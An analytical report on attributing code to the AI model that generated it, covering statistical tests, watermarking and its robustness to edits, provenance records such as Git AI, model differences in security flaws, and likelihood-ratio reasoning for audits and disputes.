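Canonne and colleagues tested Anubis on 164 small Python tasks, with 2,000 answers per task from each of three models. The suspected models were DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma, and Stable-Code generated the other programs. The AUROC was consistently above 0.9 when the thresholds were at least 70 percentage points apart, and lower when they were closer. With 1,000 answers, Canonne and colleagues reported a reliability of 80% or more.

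The Anubis paper also proves a guarantee for an idealised version of its test, but the proof assumes that the suspected model spreads its output fairly evenly over all possible programs. Language models don't do this, so the experiments are better evidence of how well the test works in practice. The three models in the experiments were small, with between one and three billion parameters each, and no experiment involved two versions of the same model.

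The investigator needs the suspected model's probabilities, and also needs the original prompt to generate comparable new programs. The prompt is often lost by the time anyone disputes a file's origin.

Few repositories contain a thousand answers to one prompt, so Anubis is better suited to finding out which model an online coding service uses. An auditor can send the service the same prompt 2,000 times.

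### How a watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the model's developer adds while the model is writing. In KGW, a widely used scheme, the pattern consists of slightly biased word choices. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2026) starts from this scheme.

Before the model picks each token, the scheme uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, usually of equal size. It adds a small number, δ, to the score of every green token before the softmax. If g is the total probability of the green tokens before this change, it becomes

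g × exp(δ) / (g × exp(δ) + 1 − g)

With δ = 2, a probability of 50% rises to 88%. The lists change with each previous token, so a reader wouldn't notice the preference.

Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a program. If there are s green tokens among T, and the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, the test calculates

z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

If the lists are equal in size, 200 tokens of ordinary code should contain about 100 green tokens. A program with 130 has a z-score of 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary programs would score that high by chance.

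### Why code leaves little room for a watermark

In code, often only one next token is plausible. After `for (int i = 1; i < count; i`, the next token is almost certain to be `++`. If `++` is red and the green tokens have a combined probability of 0.1%, δ = 2 raises that probability to only 0.7%. A δ of 10 would raise it to 96%, but the model would then usually write a different token, which would probably break the program.

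This greatly weakens the evidence in the worked example. If all 200 tokens were free choices, about 176 would be green and the z-score would be 10.8. If only 40 were free and the rest were green half the time, the program would have about 115 green tokens and a z-score of 2.2, slightly below the cutoff of 2.3 needed to limit false alarms to 1%.

Even when more than one token is likely, the bias has little effect if all the likely tokens are on the same random list, because their probabilities relative to one another stay the same (*SSG*, 2026). This happens about half the time with two likely tokens, but only about once in 500 cases with ten, which is more typical of prose. *SSG* proposes dividing the vocabulary so that the likely tokens are more evenly split between the lists.

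A different approach hides a pattern without changing the model's output probabilities. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains the idea with a model that can write only 0 or 1. Each choice is equivalent to tossing a fair coin some of the time and writing a fixed answer the rest of the time. The watermark replaces the coin tosses with a secret sequence that looks random. If the model is 90% sure of the next symbol, the coin toss happens 20% of the time. If it is 99.9% sure, the toss happens only 0.2% of the time, which leaves almost no room to hide the sequence.

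### The best recent results on code

*SWaRL* (2026) describes two kinds of code watermark besides biased token choice. One replaces certain constructs with equivalent ones according to a fixed table, and the other uses a neural network to alter the code without changing what it does.

Yu and colleagues' Grammar-Driven Watermark (GDW) refines the biased-choice method by tracking the program's syntax and favoring only green tokens that are grammatically possible at each point. It also gives names, numbers and text strings twice the bias of keywords and operators, because the model usually has more freedom in choosing them. The detector counts those tokens more heavily.

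The evaluation compared GDW with six other methods on 200-token programs in Python, Java and Go. A stronger watermark is easier to detect but makes the code fail more often, so the evaluation varied each method's strength and averaged its detection F1 over a shared range of success rates on the programming tasks. GDW had the highest score in every test, from 0.743 to 0.876 on Python and from 0.831 to 0.951 on Java and Go. On Python, it beat the next best method by 0.006 to 0.067. GDW slowed the model by 14%.

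These averages are hard to interpret because a useless detector would probably score about 0.67, not 0. No method in these tests scored below 0.666, which is almost exactly the F1 a detector would get by calling every program watermarked when half of them are. The averages also include settings at which the watermark made too many programs fail for any developer to choose them.

Changing the code afterwards did a lot of damage. The scores below are for Python programs by a Qwen model with three billion parameters.

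| Change to the code | GDW | KGW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.869 | 0.852 |
| Print statements added | 0.839 | 0.824 |
| Variables renamed | 0.837 | 0.834 |
| Comments removed | 0.736 | 0.720 |
| True and False replaced | 0.729 | 0.710 |
| Unused code added | 0.727 | 0.716 |
| Error handling added around the code | 0.724 | 0.701 |
| While loops unrolled | 0.704 | 0.693 |

If the real floor is about 0.67, removing the comments eliminates around two-thirds of what GDW could detect. Comments are ordinary prose, which allows more free choices than code does. That may explain part of the loss, but probably not all of it, because replacing True and False hurt detection as much and presumably changed far fewer tokens.

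These tests can show that a program has a watermark, but they don't identify which of several models wrote it. To identify the model, developers would need a separate key for each one, or a watermark that contains a short message. Checking more keys produces more false matches. With 20 keys and a false alarm rate of 1% for each, about 18% of unmarked programs would match at least one key.

Even a perfect detector would work only if the model's developer adds the watermark and then either shares the key or runs the test. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can skip the watermarking step. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a given model didn't write the code, unless there is good reason to think that the model's output always has one and that nobody has edited the file.

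### Records made as the code is written

When a coding agent edits code, its software can record which model it is using and which lines it changed. Nobody then has to infer the model from the code's style.

Git AI is an open-source extension to Git, the program most software projects use to track changes to their code. Whenever a supported agent edits a file, Git AI compares the file with its previous state and marks the new lines as AI-generated. It marks lines that change between agent runs as human-written.

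When someone makes a commit, Git AI combines these marks into a note attached to the commit. In the company's example, lines 1–8 and 10–21 of a file came from one agent session, and lines 9 and 22–30 came from another. For each session, the note lists the agent, the model, the user and a link to the full conversation, including the prompts. The conversation is stored outside the repository, so the prompts can be lost even if the note survives.

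Developers often rewrite a project's history, for example by combining several commits into one, which creates new commits without the old notes. Git AI therefore replays the changes, matches the lines to their earlier records and writes new notes. It lists some operations that it can't follow, including one of Git's commands for moving files.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for such records, intended to work across tools. It can identify a model as precisely as `anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101`, which is more specific than the labels in most classifier studies. But the model's name is optional, so a valid record can show only that AI wrote lines 1 to 50. The format also has a "mixed" label for AI code that a person has edited or human code that AI has edited, but no field for how much each contributed.

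### Missing and false records

A line with no AI mark may still have come from a model. Someone may have generated it before installing the recording tool, or with an agent the tool doesn't support. If a programmer pastes code from a chat window into a file, Git AI will presumably record it as human-written, because no agent reported the edit.

Records can also go missing even when everyone uses the tool as intended. According to Git AI's *Changelog*, updates to Copilot, Codex and Cursor changed the names of their editing commands, and each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI adapted. Other faults dropped notes or attached them to the wrong code when developers combined commits. One fault counted lines between AI edits as human-written. A change in Copilot caused another fault that affected the recorded model name, including when Copilot chose the model automatically.

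Finding and fixing such faults is a good sign, but it also means a record's reliability depends on which version of the software made it. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* answers a question about accuracy by saying that agents report their own lines, so the company doesn't have to guess, but it gives no error rate. An independent test could observe agents and people writing code and compare the notes with what happened.

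Ownership may matter too. Git AI is now part of OpenAI, which hired its founders in September 2026, according to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026). OpenAI therefore controls a tool that records which code came from its own models and which came from other companies' models. The extension's code is public, so outsiders can check how it assigns lines.

Commit labels are a simpler record. Some agents make commits under their own account name or email address, and others add a line such as "Generated with Claude Code". When a commit has no note, Git AI can fall back on a list of known agent addresses and usernames. This identifies the agent but not the model, and it covers the whole commit rather than individual lines.

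Such labels are easy to fake or remove. Git lets users enter any name and email address as the author of a commit, and anyone can type or delete a line in the message. Someone with write access to a repository can also change Git notes without altering the commits they describe.

*Identity-Attributed Commits* (2026), a proposed internet standard, would add digitally signed labels to commits. The signature covers a fingerprint of all the files in the commit, so it would no longer match if someone later changed them. It can show who vouched for the label, but not whether the label is true. A programmer could still sign a false statement that a person wrote the code, or that Claude wrote code that came from GPT.

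Despite these weaknesses, a detailed record is the only one of the four kinds of evidence that can identify the exact model behind a two-line edit. Git AI's notes could also supply the labelled repository code that the classifier studies lack. Researchers would have to check a sample of the records first, because a wrong model name in a record would make a classifier's correct attribution look like an error.

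## What an attribution can support in investigations, audits and disputes

Guo and colleagues propose attribution as a way to trace security flaws, investigate incidents and audit licences. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues add malware analysis, cybercrime investigation and academic integrity. Both teams tested their classifiers on benchmark programs, not on real cases. A model's name doesn't identify the user, the account or the prompt, so most of these uses need other evidence.

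### Tracing a security flaw to a model

Suppose a company finds a serious flaw in a program and a classifier attributes the program to a particular model. If that model makes the mistake more often than others do, the company could check other code attributed to the model first. Whether this helps depends on how much models differ in how often they make the mistake.

Veracode, which sells security scanners, has tested this repeatedly. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. Each model completes a function without instructions about security, and a scanner checks the result. In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average pass rate of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scored highest, at 73%. The table adds details of the October results from Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer,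 mostly where it was easy* (2026).

| Pass rates compared by | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Model (18 models) | about 44% | 73% |
| Type of flaw | 12.6% (log injection) | 87.4% (weak cryptography) |
| Programming language | 31% (Java) | 64% |

The weakest model failed about twice as often as the best ones, which is a useful difference. But models failed on log injection, in which unfiltered text from a user reaches a log file, about seven times as often as on cryptography. A company doesn't need a classifier to see which language a program uses and whether it logs user input.

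Many models also score too similarly for it to matter which one wrote the code. In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%. On 80 tasks, a gap of three percentage points is two or three answers, which could easily be chance if each model answered each task once.

Family labels would help even less. In the spring, Veracode found GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 about level with the older GPT-4.1, while GPT-5 models with extended reasoning passed 70–72% of the tasks. All of them would have the label "OpenAI". (The October announcement nevertheless gives the previous record as 68%, so the rounds may not be fully comparable.)

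The breakdowns by flaw and language also need some caution. Vonk noticed that the four flaw types average 50.4% and the four languages 52.9%, while the 18 models average 62.1%. Unequal numbers of tasks could explain this, but Veracode described a design with equal numbers in the spring. More likely, the breakdowns include models that are not among the 18. The July figures have the same problem. Coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, but the overall average was 56%, which is impossible if all three figures cover the same models.

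So the newest models may be less uneven than the table suggests. If they still pass about 85% of the tasks on the two easier flaw types and average 62% overall, they pass about 39% on the two harder ones. That 46-point gap would still be larger than the 29-point gap between the best and worst models.

Other tests also show modest differences between leading models. In *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026), four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google attempted 200 tasks. Between 24% and 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to provoke. Checkmarx, another security company, paid for the study.

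In repository code, vulnerability rates again depended more on the programming language than on the tool. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) scanned 7,703 GitHub files whose comments credited one of four AI tools. Across the tools, vulnerability rates ranged from 16.2% to 18.5% for Python and from 8.7% to 9.0% for JavaScript. The files date from early 2024 and about nine in ten credited ChatGPT, so this is weak evidence about the other tools.

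Security rankings of programming languages vary between settings. Python was riskier than JavaScript in the GitHub files but was the safest language in Veracode's July test. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found the most weaknesses in JavaScript and the fewest in Go, and the types of weakness varied by model.

An average pass rate can hide differences in the types of flaw that models produce, and these differences make the best case for attribution. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, had six models write web applications and recorded which flaws tended to appear with which features in each model's code. These records often predicted flaws in new applications, including kinds of application that the team had left out when compiling the records.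 Models therefore seem to repeat particular insecure patterns. How much it helps to know which model wrote the code depends on whether that model's record predicts its flaws better than another model's record would, because patterns shared by all six models would also produce good predictions.

Anyone who has the code needed for attribution can run ordinary scanners on it directly, which is simpler than guessing the model and then guessing its flaws. Kordonsky and colleagues used such scanners to establish which flaws the applications had. The model's name is more useful for a flaw that scanners miss. Even then, the company should first give the same task to several models many times to confirm that the suspected one makes the mistake more often.

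### Malicious code, licences and developers' terms

In a malware case, investigators mainly want to know who wrote or used the program. If two samples share a human programmer's style, the same person may have written both. A shared model style is much weaker evidence of a common author, because many people use the same model.

Investigators can still use the model's name to decide where to look for records. If the code seems to come from a commercial model, the model's developer may have logs that connect a conversation to an account, and investigators could request them through the legal process. They would then need to match the logs to the code and show who controlled the account. If another company provided access to the model, that company may have the useful logs. If someone ran an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no logs of that use. An attacker can also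 have a second model rewrite the program, which would send investigators to the wrong company.

In a licence audit, the auditor usually checks whether a program contains copied code and, if so, what that code's licence requires. Knowing which model wrote the program doesn't establish either, so the auditor still has to find the original, compare the two texts and read the licence. The attribution is more useful if the company's own rules exclude certain models, or if the company hopes to rely on a provider's promise to defend customers against copyright claims. Such a promise normally depends on the product and contract, so the company would also need its account records.

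A developer might use attribution to enforce terms that forbid customers from training rival models on its output. If a classifier attributes a rival model's code to the developer's model, that is evidence of a resemblance, but the rival may have picked up the style from public code or another model. Logs of large numbers of systematic requests from accounts connected to the rival would be much better evidence. Finding output from the developer's model in the rival's training data would also be relevant, though another customer could have published it legitimately.

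### Declarations by suppliers and students

A supplier may promise that it used only approved models, or that it didn't use a particular one. Identifying the model comes closest to settling the question when an auditor is checking a promise like this, but the auditor still needs to know which versions the promise covers, whether it includes small edits and when the code was written. If the supplier recorded which model wrote the code, those records would be better evidence than a classifier's label. A label that conflicts with them gives the auditor a reason to ask about a file.

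The model's name is less useful for checking a student's declaration. If the student declares no AI use, an investigator needs to know whether AI wrote any of the code, and a classifier that can only choose among AI models can't determine that. If the student declares that ChatGPT helped only with debugging, confirming that the model was ChatGPT wouldn't show how much of the code it wrote.

Research on identifying students by their coding style suggests how cautious a teacher should be. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (Horváth, 2026) compared classifiers on six sets of student code. The classifiers picked the right student 9.4% of the time on average from the final code alone, and 23.3% when they also used the project's history, such as the timing and size of changes.

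Horváth concludes that such results can support a teacher's review but can't prove authorship. A student's code may look unusual because the student learned a better method, followed a course example or had permitted help. The same explanations apply when a classifier finds that a student's work resembles a model's. A teacher would usually learn more from earlier drafts and from talking with the student about how the program works.

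### How far one label changes the odds

Suppose a supplier promised not to use model A, and an auditor runs a classifier on 10,000 AI-generated files. The classifier labels 95% of A's code and 1.25% of other models' code as A. A five-model classifier would have these rates if it were right 95% of the time for every model and spread its errors evenly over the other four labels.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the label if A wrote the file, divided by the chance of seeing it if another model did:

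0.95 / 0.0125 = 76

The label therefore makes the odds that A wrote the file 76 times higher. To get a probability, the auditor also needs a prior, which is an estimate made before seeing the classifier's result. If A wrote 1% of the files, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 76 gives odds of 76 to 99, or a probability of 43%.

Counting files gives the same answer. Model A wrote 100 of the 10,000 files, and 95 of those receive the label A. About 124 of the 9,900 files by other models also receive it, so model A wrote only 95 of the 219 files with that label, or 43%.

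| Probability before the label | Probability after the label |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 99% |

The auditor would be wrong to report a 95% chance that A wrote the file, because 95% is the classifier's recall for A, not its precision.

Even if the supplier kept its promise, about 125 of the 10,000 files would get the label. If 200 did, the auditor could estimate that A wrote about 80, since (200 − 125) / (0.95 − 0.0125) = 80. That would be evidence of a broken promise, but it wouldn't identify the 80 files.

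These results depend on the 1.25% error rate, which is an estimate. If it came from 40 errors on 3,200 test programs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.7%, and the probability would then be between 36% and 52% instead of exactly 43%. Code from unlisted models could raise the error rate much further. If the rate rose to 11%, the likelihood ratio would fall to 8.6 and the probability to 8%.

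### Why several files don't multiply the ratio

If two files from the same project both get the label A, multiplying 76 by 76 is valid only if errors on the two files are independent, given the model that wrote them. If they are, the combined ratio is 5,776, which raises the probability from 1% to 98%.

Files in one project often share instructions, templates, libraries, a formatting tool and a human editor. If these make model B's code look like A's in one file, they will probably do so in the next. Suppose that once the classifier has mistaken one of B's files for A's, it makes the same mistake on 40% of the other files in that project. If it still recognises 95% of A's files, a second "A" label multiplies the odds that A wrote the code by 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. Together, the two labels multiply the odds by about 180, which makes the probability 65%. If the project's style decided every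 label, ten files would be no better evidence than one.

Selective reporting makes this worse. In a project of 50 files by other models, there is a 47% chance that at least one gets the label A, even if the errors are independent. If only one does, an auditor who reports just that file leaves out 49 labels for other models, each of which is evidence against A's authorship, with a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.9875, or about 1 to 20.

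To get a ratio for a whole project, researchers would need to test the classifier on many whole projects whose source models are known and that were kept entirely out of the training data. They would then measure how often each pattern of labels occurs. A test on separate programming exercises, even thousands of them, can't provide this ratio.

### What a wrong answer costs

The same 43% can be good enough for one purpose and far too low for another. Let F be the cost of acting on a wrong label and M the cost of ignoring a right one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability is higher than

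F / (F + M)

Suppose checking a wrong lead takes an investigator an hour, while missing a right one adds 20 hours of work later. Checking a lead is then worthwhile if the probability that it is right exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, so a probability of 43% easily justifies a look. The classifier has reduced 10,000 files to 219, and the investigator can discard the wrong ones after reading them.

A student can lose a degree over an accusation, and a supplier can lose a contract. If a false accusation is 50 times as bad as a missed violation, an accusation is justified only when the probability of a violation is above 50/51, or about 98%. One label with a likelihood ratio of 76 can raise the probability that high only if other evidence had already raised it to about 40%. How much worse a false accusation is than a missed violation is a matter of judgement, but it's hard to think of a reasonable choice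 that would justify an accusation at 43%.

How an attribution is reported should also depend on its use. Horváth considers reporting a single best match the least defensible use of attribution in teaching, because it turns a ranking into a claim about one person. A ranked list suits a review better. When the question is which model wrote the code, listing the two or three most plausible candidates would also prompt an investigator to look for evidence that distinguishes them.

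### What a report should disclose

A reader needs enough information to judge whether the classifier's test resembles the case. At a minimum, the report should include:

- The exact versions of the candidate models, the dates of the training samples, and whether "none of the listed models" was a possible answer. If a label covers a family, the report should list its members.
- The full confusion matrix with counts. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because the likelihood ratio depends on how often the classifier gives this particular label to other models' code. If it made no such errors on 300 test programs, the true rate could still be about 1%, so the report shouldn't treat it as zero.
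- Results on code from unlisted models, particularly recent ones and close relatives of the named model.
- The programming language, length and type of the test code, whether it had comments, and whether the test used held-out tasks. The report should also describe any editing, minifying or rewriting that the disputed file may have gone through, and say whether the test covered it.
- Every file the examiner tested and every label, including those that don't fit the conclusion.
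- How the examiner calibrated any probability, and what prior it assumes.

The conclusion should compare explanations instead of naming an author. For example, an examiner could write, "This label is about 76 times as likely if model A wrote the file as if one of the other four listed models did. The test did not cover unlisted models or edited code." The examiner can leave the prior probability of each explanation to the investigator or court, who may have other evidence about which models the supplier used.

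The ratio also depends on which models are being compared. If the dispute is whether GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini wrote a file, the relevant error rate is how often the classifier confuses those two. An average over several unrelated models would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Legal duties to mark AI-generated code

A legal duty to mark AI output could reduce the need for classifiers, but only if it covered code and required the mark to identify the model. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. This duty may well cover code, which is a form of text, but that is open to dispute because the article doesn't mention code.

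The article exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. Some code completion and small repairs might qualify, but generating a complete program probably wouldn't. The article also requires some publishers of AI-generated text to disclose its origin, but only if the text informs the public about matters of public interest, which a program would rarely do.

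Article 50 doesn't require the mark to name the model, its version or the user. A provider could comply by marking the output only as AI-generated, so an investigator who found such a mark in a file would still need other evidence to identify the model.
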